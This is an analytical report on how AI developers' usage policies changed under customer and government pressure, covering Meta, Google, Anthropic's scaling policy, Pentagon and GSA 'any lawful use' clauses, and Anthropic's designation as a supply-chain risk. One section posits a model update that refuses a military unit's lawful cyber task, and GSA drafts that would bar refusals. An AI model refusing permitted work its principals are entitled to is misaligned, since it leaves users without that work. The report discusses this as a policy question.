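Meta's policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", as quoted by NDTV. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reports more than a dozen recipients, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir.

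Some contractors had started work before the announcement. Lockheed Martin (2024) said the same day that its engineers had built Llama into a tool for processing large amounts of data. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and that Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting it for national security missions.

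Meta must therefore have discussed military uses with at least some of these companies before it published the exception. The companies may have asked for permission, or Meta may have approached them. Fortune describes Meta as wanting the US government to use its AI and assembling partners for that purpose, which suggests that much of the initiative came from Meta.

Customers' leverage over Meta's revenue cannot explain the change, because Llama was free and Meta would have lost no payment for it if Lockheed Martin had chosen another model. Meta may have hoped for other benefits, such as goodwill in Washington or wider adoption of its technology, but these would have mattered whether or not a few customers dominated its sales.

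The exception also mattered more to large US contractors than to foreign armies. A large contractor's lawyers check the licences of the software it uses, so it needed written permission, whereas a foreign army running Llama on its own machines could have ignored the ban with little risk.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI principles, published in 2018, included a list of four "applications we will not pursue". The list was still online on 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, but Google removed it on 4 February. It had ruled out:

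- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- uses that contravene international law and human rights.

In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Critics could previously point to a weapon and say that Google had promised not to build it, but now they would have to show that Google's oversight was inappropriate, which is much harder.

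Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the revision in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. They presented governments as allies rather than customers, and their explanation is equally consistent with a changed view of national security and a wish for defence contracts.

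Fortune (2025) notes that the revision came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. If Google was trying to please the new administration, its motive may have had little to do with sales, since the US government can also sue or regulate Google.

Google also had a commercial motive. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that Google adopted its principles after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract it did not renew. Removing the pledge made it easier for Google to return to such work, but no public record shows an agency asking for the change.

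### Anthropic's commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more powerful models if it could not put those protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this promise always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protections.

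Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

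Anthropic still promises to delay some models, such as those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, but the conditions depend on its competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing such a model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

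Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer cannot keep the world safe by stopping alone. If a cautious developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report that the old framework gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

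Neither stated reason involves a customer, but the timing is suspicious. In the same week, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to drop its limits on military use or risk losing its contract, according to Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. xAI had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems, which gave it an alternative to Claude (Fortune, 2026).

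The substance of the dispute suggests that the Pentagon did not cause Anthropic to withdraw its commitment to pause. Anthropic was refusing to allow AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, which its usage policy prohibited. The commitment to pause concerned when Anthropic could train and release models. The Pentagon is not known to have asked for that commitment to change, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's actual demands two days after withdrawing it. A company trying to placate a customer would be unlikely to concede something else and then refuse what the customer wanted.

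Work on the change also began long before the dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at Anthropic, had pushed for it for about a year, so he would have started several months before the Pentagon signed its agreement in July 2025. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told CNN that the change was "separate and unrelated" to the talks. The source may have had reasons to protect the company, so Karnofsky's timetable and the mismatch between the change and the Pentagon's demands are better evidence.

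Competition is a more plausible cause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", though he presented this more as a safety argument than a commercial one. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

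Customers still matter in this explanation, but large ones have no special role. A long pause would give every Anthropic customer a reason to try a rival's newer model, so the company would have faced much the same pressure if its revenue had come evenly from thousands of buyers.

How much protection the public lost is disputed. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it did not lower any existing protection. They also value its new risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months and which also cover internal-only models that pose significant extra risks. Their main concern is that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies release will attract less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause would have. Other developers might also use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

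### Political content and automated publishing

The revisions that Anthropic most directly attributes to its users concern political uses of Claude, not military ones. An earlier version of the company's usage policy banned using Claude to promote any candidate, party or political position, or to lobby officials. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced the blanket ban with narrower rules against deceptive or disruptive uses. According to Neowin, users had said the old rules were too broad and got in the way of legitimate research and writing.

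In the same revision, Anthropic specified that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as human oversight of legal, financial and employment applications, applied only to output that reaches consumers. Neowin describes this as a clarification. It favoured business customers, who could use Claude for internal analysis without meeting those requirements.

The usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 loosened two more rules. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic removed its ban on using personal data to target individual voters. It also removed automatically generated content for publication from its list of high-risk uses, which had required human review and disclosure of AI involvement. According to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), the targeting ban had obstructed work such as a civic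 group translating voting instructions into other languages.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives two reasons for revising the policy each year: customer feedback and the changing abilities of Anthropic's models. Anthropic thus acknowledges that customers influence the policy, but not that their spending gives them leverage. It identifies no large buyer behind these changes, and a small charity could have made the argument about voting instructions as well as a company that spends millions. A publisher might have pressed for the change on automated content, but there is no public evidence that one did.

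### Rules that held or became stricter

Looking only at rules that loosened would exaggerate customers' influence, because it would leave out examples of developers disappointing an important customer. The clearest example is Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance.

In 2025, reporters described White House officials as frustrated by Anthropic's restrictions on law enforcement's use of Claude. According to Gizmodo, agencies were already using Claude for national security work such as cybersecurity, but Anthropic's usage policy restricted domestic surveillance and had fewer exceptions than competitors' policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, restricted only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might allow legally authorised monitoring.

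The officials' frustration had no visible effect on the published rules. Anthropic (2025) rewrote the wording on law enforcement in the policy that took effect on 15 September 2025, but did not change the limits on surveillance. Those limits also stayed in place after the company refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. ConductAtlas detected an edit to the policy on 6 March, about a week after the refusal, and found that it only removed a redundant title.

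Anthropic's November 2026 policy then made the rules more explicit. It specifies that the ban on tracking people without consent covers both live tracking and the analysis of data already collected, and it forbids using Claude to build or improve surveillance tools. In spring 2026, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded that the ban on weapons already covered designing weapons and the means of delivering them. The ban now also names the software and components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones and other autonomous vehicles.

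Anthropic gave misuse as a reason, having found several attempts to use Claude to develop software that guides or controls weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026). Some rules loosened and others tightened in the same revision, so greater capability explains the November changes better than pressure from any one customer.

Anthropic describes most of the November changes as clarifications, so the changes may have banned little that it previously allowed. They can still affect customers, because once a rule is explicit, a company's clients or its own lawyers can hold the company to it (Cornelißen 2026, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*). Enforcement also became stricter. Rijo notes that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous policy referred to violations it had learned of.

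Two facts limit what can be inferred from the stricter text. Anthropic kept its right to tailor restrictions for government customers, so the agencies most interested in surveillance or weapons could still negotiate different terms. Its relationship with the Pentagon had also broken down by November, so stricter wording probably put less government business at risk than it would have a year earlier.

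Anthropic also now states in the policy that its rules do not categorically exclude any line of business, which offers some reassurance to customers in controversial industries. A missile manufacturer may therefore use Claude for payroll but not for work on its missiles. OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" did not distinguish between a customer's industry and how the customer used the product.

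### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules on national security between January 2024 and February 2025, so comparing them does little to show what caused the change. They may all have wanted to supply the US government, or their leaders may all have come to believe that democracies needed the best AI. A developer with no prospect of government work would make a better comparison, but all four had that prospect.

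Meta's and Google's delays are only weak evidence about what caused their policy changes. Meta kept its ban for almost ten months after OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare", and Google kept its pledge for almost thirteen. These delays make a single industry-wide cause in January 2024 less likely, but each company could have been responding to its rivals, to its own talks with agencies or to changing politics.

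In the table, "strong" means the developer connected the change to customers' needs and nothing important contradicts that. "Moderate" means some evidence points to customers, but another explanation fits about as well. "Weak" means there is little evidence beyond timing or a plausible motive.

| Revision | Does the timing fit? | Is there a record of a request? | Does the stated reason point to customers? | Evidence of customer influence |
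|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "military and warfare", January 2024 | Yes, it was planning work with DARPA | No | Partly | Moderate |
| Anthropic makes exceptions for agencies, 2024 | Yes, it was opening sales to them | No, but Anthropic cited their needs | Yes | Strong for their needs, weak for leverage |
| Meta opens Llama to US defence, November 2024 | Yes, contractors had begun work | No | Partly | Moderate, but no Llama sales were at stake |
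| Google removes its pledge, February 2025 | Only loosely | No | No, it cited global competition | Weak |
| Anthropic loosens its political rules, 2025 and 2026 | No particular sale is known | Yes, general feedback | Yes, to users in general | Strong for users in general, none for a large customer |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Yes, the Pentagon's ultimatum came that week | No, the Pentagon's known demands were different | No, it cited other developers | Weak |
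| Anthropic keeps its surveillance limits in 2025 and spells them out in 2026 | Officials had already complained | Officials were reportedly frustrated | Not applicable | Evidence against, at least for the published policy |

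## Contracts that allow any lawful use

Since January 2026, the Pentagon has had a standard clause to ask for in negotiations with AI developers. This any-lawful-use clause lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. Legislators, courts and, in part, the customer's own officials then set the limits instead of the developer.

A clause allowing any lawful use gives the customer permission but does not require the developer to build anything new. A model trained to refuse certain requests may go on refusing them unless another term deals with refusals. A customer that breaks the law with the model also breaks the contract.

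The clause also does not specify who decides whether a doubtful use is lawful. In practice the customer's lawyers decide first, because the customer knows how it is using the model and the developer often does not. The developer can object afterwards, but only if it learns of the use.

### Four ways to write the contract

Suppose the police force from the earlier example wants to follow protest organisers across social media. Its lawyers think the law allows this but are not sure. Two years later, the legislature passes a law that plainly allows it.

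| Arrangement | Who decides the doubtful case | What happens when the new law passes |
|---|---|---|
| The usage policy applies | The developer, which interprets its own ban on tracking people without consent | Nothing, until the developer revises its policy |
| Any lawful use except named ones | Both sides, by asking whether the work counts as, say, "mass surveillance", and a court if they disagree | The named bans stay in force |
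| Any lawful use, with existing law restated | The police force's lawyers, unless someone takes the force to court | The force may track the organisers, unless the contract fixed the law as it stood at signing |
| Any lawful use, but the developer keeps its safeguards | The force's lawyers on paper, but the developer in practice, because it controls the filters | The force gains permission, but the model may still refuse until the developer adjusts it |

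Contract terms that restate the law add little protection, since the customer already had to obey it. Letting the developer keep its safeguards can add a lot, but only if the developer runs the model or its filters. Anthropic could not do this on the Pentagon's classified systems. A single contract can combine several such arrangements, as OpenAI's does.

### From the seller's licence to the buyer's clause

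US purchasing rules generally tell agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the seller offers the public, if that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates catalogue contracts that other agencies buy from, typically includes sellers' standard licences in those contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A developer's usage policy can therefore apply to an agency much as it does to a private customer such as a bank.

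Tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over the permitted scope of use began before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* dates them to the last quarter of 2025.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the one setting out his AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. They also had 90 days to create tests of models' "objectivity", to be used as a main criterion for buying them.

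Under a contract that allows any lawful use, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026).

The January instruction is the clearest evidence that at least one large customer wants looser rules than developers have set. It also changed the bargaining, because the Pentagon was now asking every developer for the same terms, and a developer that refused could lose the work to any rival that accepted.

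### The xAI, OpenAI and Google agreements

xAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February. Google, like both of them, had held a Pentagon agreement since July 2025. OpenAI has published its main contract terms, but xAI and Google have not published comparable wording. If officials followed the January instruction, the xAI and Google contracts should now contain an any-lawful-use clause too, but the instruction is no guide to any exceptions or safeguards that came with it.

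OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract itself begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Its limits are narrower than OpenAI's list:

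- The Pentagon may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- It may not use the model for other high-stakes decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities.
- It may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the surveillance laws the contract names.
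- It may not use the model for domestic law enforcement except as the law permits.

Each limit refers to existing law or policy, so the original wording mostly restated rules the Pentagon already had to follow. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that went further. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

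The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept at least one named ban after issuing the January instruction. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

OpenAI also relies heavily on safeguards. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety systems, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon's. It argues that these safeguards make its agreement stronger than earlier ones, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare more plainly, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans. OpenAI accepted weaker wording on weapons but has a better chance of noticing a breach.

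OpenAI says it previously avoided classified work because its safeguards were not ready. As when it changed its policy on military use in 2024, it stood to gain more from a new contract than it risked losing from an existing one.

### Whether a contract can freeze the law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not widen its permission by changing them. Two founders of a legal technology company take up this claim in a piece published the same day as the amendment, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

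The published wording gives a date for only one policy, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The separate sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. If the Pentagon rewrote its policy to require less human control, its lawyers could argue that the ban had narrowed too. OpenAI could answer that the dated reference and its own public statement show what both sides meant.

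In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates the memorandum to 6 June, so the update was due in early September.

The same memorandum also threatens the arrangement in which a developer keeps its safeguards. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks a soldier's request arguably prevents use of the system, and OpenAI's contract lets it update its filters at its own discretion.

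The Pentagon might treat its agreement with OpenAI as advance approval, or it might renegotiate. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can waive this requirement for up to a year at a time when national security requires it.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian purchasing began with similar demands but moved in the other direction. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the developer's or seller's "discretionary policies", although neither would have had to retrain the model to comply.

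The draft clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concludes that the clause also overrode developers' safety policies. An agency and a contractor could avoid this by agreeing to change the licence terms for a particular order.

Many of the companies bound by the clause would have been unable to comply. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for the compliance of an AI developer whose standard terms it had accepted with a click and could not negotiate. The federal government, one of the world's largest buyers, would have been relying on one of the developer's smaller customers, which had almost no leverage, to impose its demand.

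GSA published a new draft in June after strong objections from industry. The draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work set out in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Under such a licence, a developer can see the intended use before it signs and decline the order.

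Contractors still objected that GSA had placed the clause in the highest-ranking part of the contract, above the seller's commercial terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to limit this priority to terms that protect government data, and to excuse contractors when an AI developer refuses to change its standard terms.

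GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing policy that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text in detail and mentions neither a licence for any lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals, which suggests that GSA dropped both.

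The final clause also softened a separate demand about models' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office required AI contractors to document and disclose more about their models, and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies. These rules concern a model's answers rather than its permitted uses, but they also give a customer influence over how a developer trains it.

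GSA's March draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to keep their models free of "ideological dogmas". The final clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the earlier requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considered the final version much less open to political abuse but saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

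GSA received more than 75 comments in the summer alone, and many of the changes match what sellers had requested. Even a very large customer may therefore not get the terms it first proposes when most of its suppliers object together. The Pentagon, by contrast, faced a divided industry in February, with xAI and OpenAI ready to sign.

### Buying Americans' location data

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell them. The files often identify phones by number rather than by owner, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is easy to match to a person. An analyst can do this for one suspect, but a capable model could do it for millions of people and add their web browsing and social contacts.

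The law on government purchases of personal data is unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. The ruling did not address data that anyone can buy, and US agencies have argued that they can buy it without a warrant.

If the contract required only that the use be lawful, the Pentagon could act on that view. Anthropic's current ban on tracking people, which also covers data already collected, would forbid the work. A contract that barred only "mass surveillance" would probably prohibit a search through millions of phones, but the two sides could disagree about whether it prohibited a search through five hundred.

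OpenAI's original wording might have allowed the work too. Pentagon lawyers could have argued that openly sold data is not "private information", or that monitoring under internal rules is not "unconstrained". The March amendment removes most of this doubt by naming commercially acquired data.

The ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, which leaves some doubt about what it prohibits. If an analyst used the model to search a data broker's file for foreign agents and it also produced profiles of thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could call those profiles incidental.

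### A weapon that selects its own targets

A drone might patrol a strip of coast for six hours and attack any missile launcher it recognises. An officer would have chosen the area, the hours and the type of target, but no one would approve the individual strikes.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not forbid such a weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most weapons of this kind before the Pentagon develops or fields them. The officer's choices before the flight might count as appropriate judgment. People also disagree about which weapons are autonomous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should fix this problem by updating its definitions.

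An any-lawful-use clause would let the Pentagon use a model in this drone once it had passed review. OpenAI's contract might too, because its ban applies only where law or policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon could say that its policy requires human judgment, not human control. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is more likely to cover the drone, although Anthropic and the Pentagon could still argue over whether the officer's instructions mean it isn't autonomous.

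OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is a weaker obstacle where the link is reliable, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send its position to the drone. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and security-cleared staff to detect this use by the Pentagon.

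### An update that makes the model refuse a lawful order

A developer releases a new version of its model with stronger protections against being used for hacking. A military cyber unit has lawful orders to disable an enemy's air defence network. The old version helped with such work, but the new one refuses to.

An any-lawful-use clause permits the unit to use the model but does not guarantee that the model will do the work, so it does not settle this case. GSA tried to add such a guarantee for civilian agencies in its March draft. The draft would apparently have required a contractor to switch off a separate filter that enforced the developer's policy, but not to retrain a model that had learned to refuse. Whether a refusal breached the contract could therefore have depended on whether it came from a filter or from training.

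In *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) doubt that contractors could comply with a ban on refusals. Developers build many limits into the model, and a company that only resells the model cannot remove them. Ramsden and Loring advise contractors to record government requests that models refuse.

Advance testing is a more practical remedy. Under the March draft, contractors would make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. The cyber unit could have found the refusal in that time and asked for a fix.

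The June memorandum goes further by requiring government approval for material changes to national security systems. This protects the unit from a sudden refusal, but it can also delay repairs. If an update fixes a flaw that lets outsiders steal data from the model, the unit stays exposed until officials approve the update.

### Who should decide

The first argument for the clause is that the military already answers to the public. The White House memorandum describes a chain of accountability from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but the public has no similar control over a developer's executives. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, the armed forces would also have to follow different rules for each product.

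Supporters of developers' limits can reply that when a company declines to sell for one purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose by other means. The memorandum directs agencies to use several suppliers and lets them build their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable. And elected legislators do not settle every question that "lawful use" leaves to the government. The Pentagon, for example, writes Directive 3000.09 itself and can change it without a vote in Congress.

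Developers argue that the law lags behind what AI can do. In the February statement on the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei gave the example of purchased data, because legislators wrote the rules for it before anyone could cheaply assemble scattered records into a picture of each person's life. Amodei also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, a judgment that developers are well placed to make. In addition, sellers in most markets may choose what they sell.

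Rosen's objection that contracts cannot replace public law applies here too. A developer can change its policy at any time, for commercial or political reasons. The freedom that lets one company refuse surveillance work would also let another refuse to help defend an ally. When only one company has a suitable model, its refusal works almost like a veto, so its freedom to choose what to sell matters less to the rest of the public.

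The strength of that last objection depends on the alternatives. In February 2026 it was fairly weak, since the Pentagon reached agreements with two of Anthropic's competitors at about the time Anthropic refused its terms. It would be stronger if one developer moved well ahead of the others, or if replacing a model on a classified network took many months.

The government's worry about losing a tool during an operation is more serious, but it applies mainly to safeguards and updates. A written ban on named uses cannot stop a drone in flight, and both sides know about it before they sign. The Pentagon therefore has a stronger case against a developer's control over a working system than against a short list of forbidden uses. For the public, however, that control matters more than the list, because a ban gives much less protection if the developer cannot monitor or enforce it.

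## What a government can do when a developer refuses

A business that cannot get the terms it wants from an AI developer can buy elsewhere. When Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause in February 2026, the US government did much more than that. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the emails, memoranda and sworn statements filed there make this the best-documented case of a customer pressing a developer to drop its rules.

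### How a negotiation became an ultimatum

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together for about two years without a public quarrel. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard those bans as a security risk at the time.

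The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons and warned that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

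A military operation then made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the question. Before the government took any action, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

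On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with any agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

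Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The penalties

In a post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during those six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

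Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it uses to offer AI to other agencies. The Treasury ended all its use of Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

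The ban on contractors could have done far more damage than the loss of these customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the Pentagon, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have stopped them from selling Claude and from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

On 3 March, Hegseth made two formal designations, one under Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act).

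| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to a product or system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
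| Which court hears a challenge | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | The California court set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies.

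Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations. He emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Which of these tools a private customer has

Some of what the government did is open to any buyer.

| Means of pressure | Could a private customer use it? | How the government used it |
|---|---|---|
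| Cancel the contract | Yes | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic |
| Buy from a rival | Yes | The Pentagon reached agreements with xAI and OpenAI in the same month |
| Keep the product out of work that suppliers do for the customer | Yes, by writing this into its own contracts | Both designations did this, with legal force |
| Stop other buyers from purchasing the product | Only by persuading them | Trump ordered every federal agency to stop |
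| Forbid suppliers all dealings with the developer | It could ask, but suppliers could ignore it in their other business | Hegseth announced such a ban |
| Make an official finding that the product endangers national security | No | Hegseth made two |
| Compel the developer to supply the product | No | Hegseth threatened this but did not do it |
| Threaten criminal penalties | No | Trump did so on 27 February |
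| Keep a new model off the market | No | The Commerce Department did this in June, for reasons that may be unrelated |

The first three tools would have been enough to end the relationship and keep Claude out of military systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues in its analysis of the California case that the government can drop a supplier by ordinary means, without extraordinary powers. The remaining tools harm the developer's business with others. In the earlier test for leverage, they all count as H, the further harm a customer can inflict, which has almost no limit when the customer is a state.

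A designation is also quicker than suspending or debarring a contractor, because Section 3252 omits the procedures the government normally has to follow. Congress presumably left them out because it had foreign enemies in mind, who have no right to them. Lawfare traces the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks.

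### The Pentagon's case for excluding Claude

The Pentagon's strongest argument concerns how Anthropic trains a model before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling on the 2018 Act, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A military lawyer can read a contract and see which two uses it forbids, but cannot work out from a general principle how Claude will respond to an unfamiliar order during a battle.

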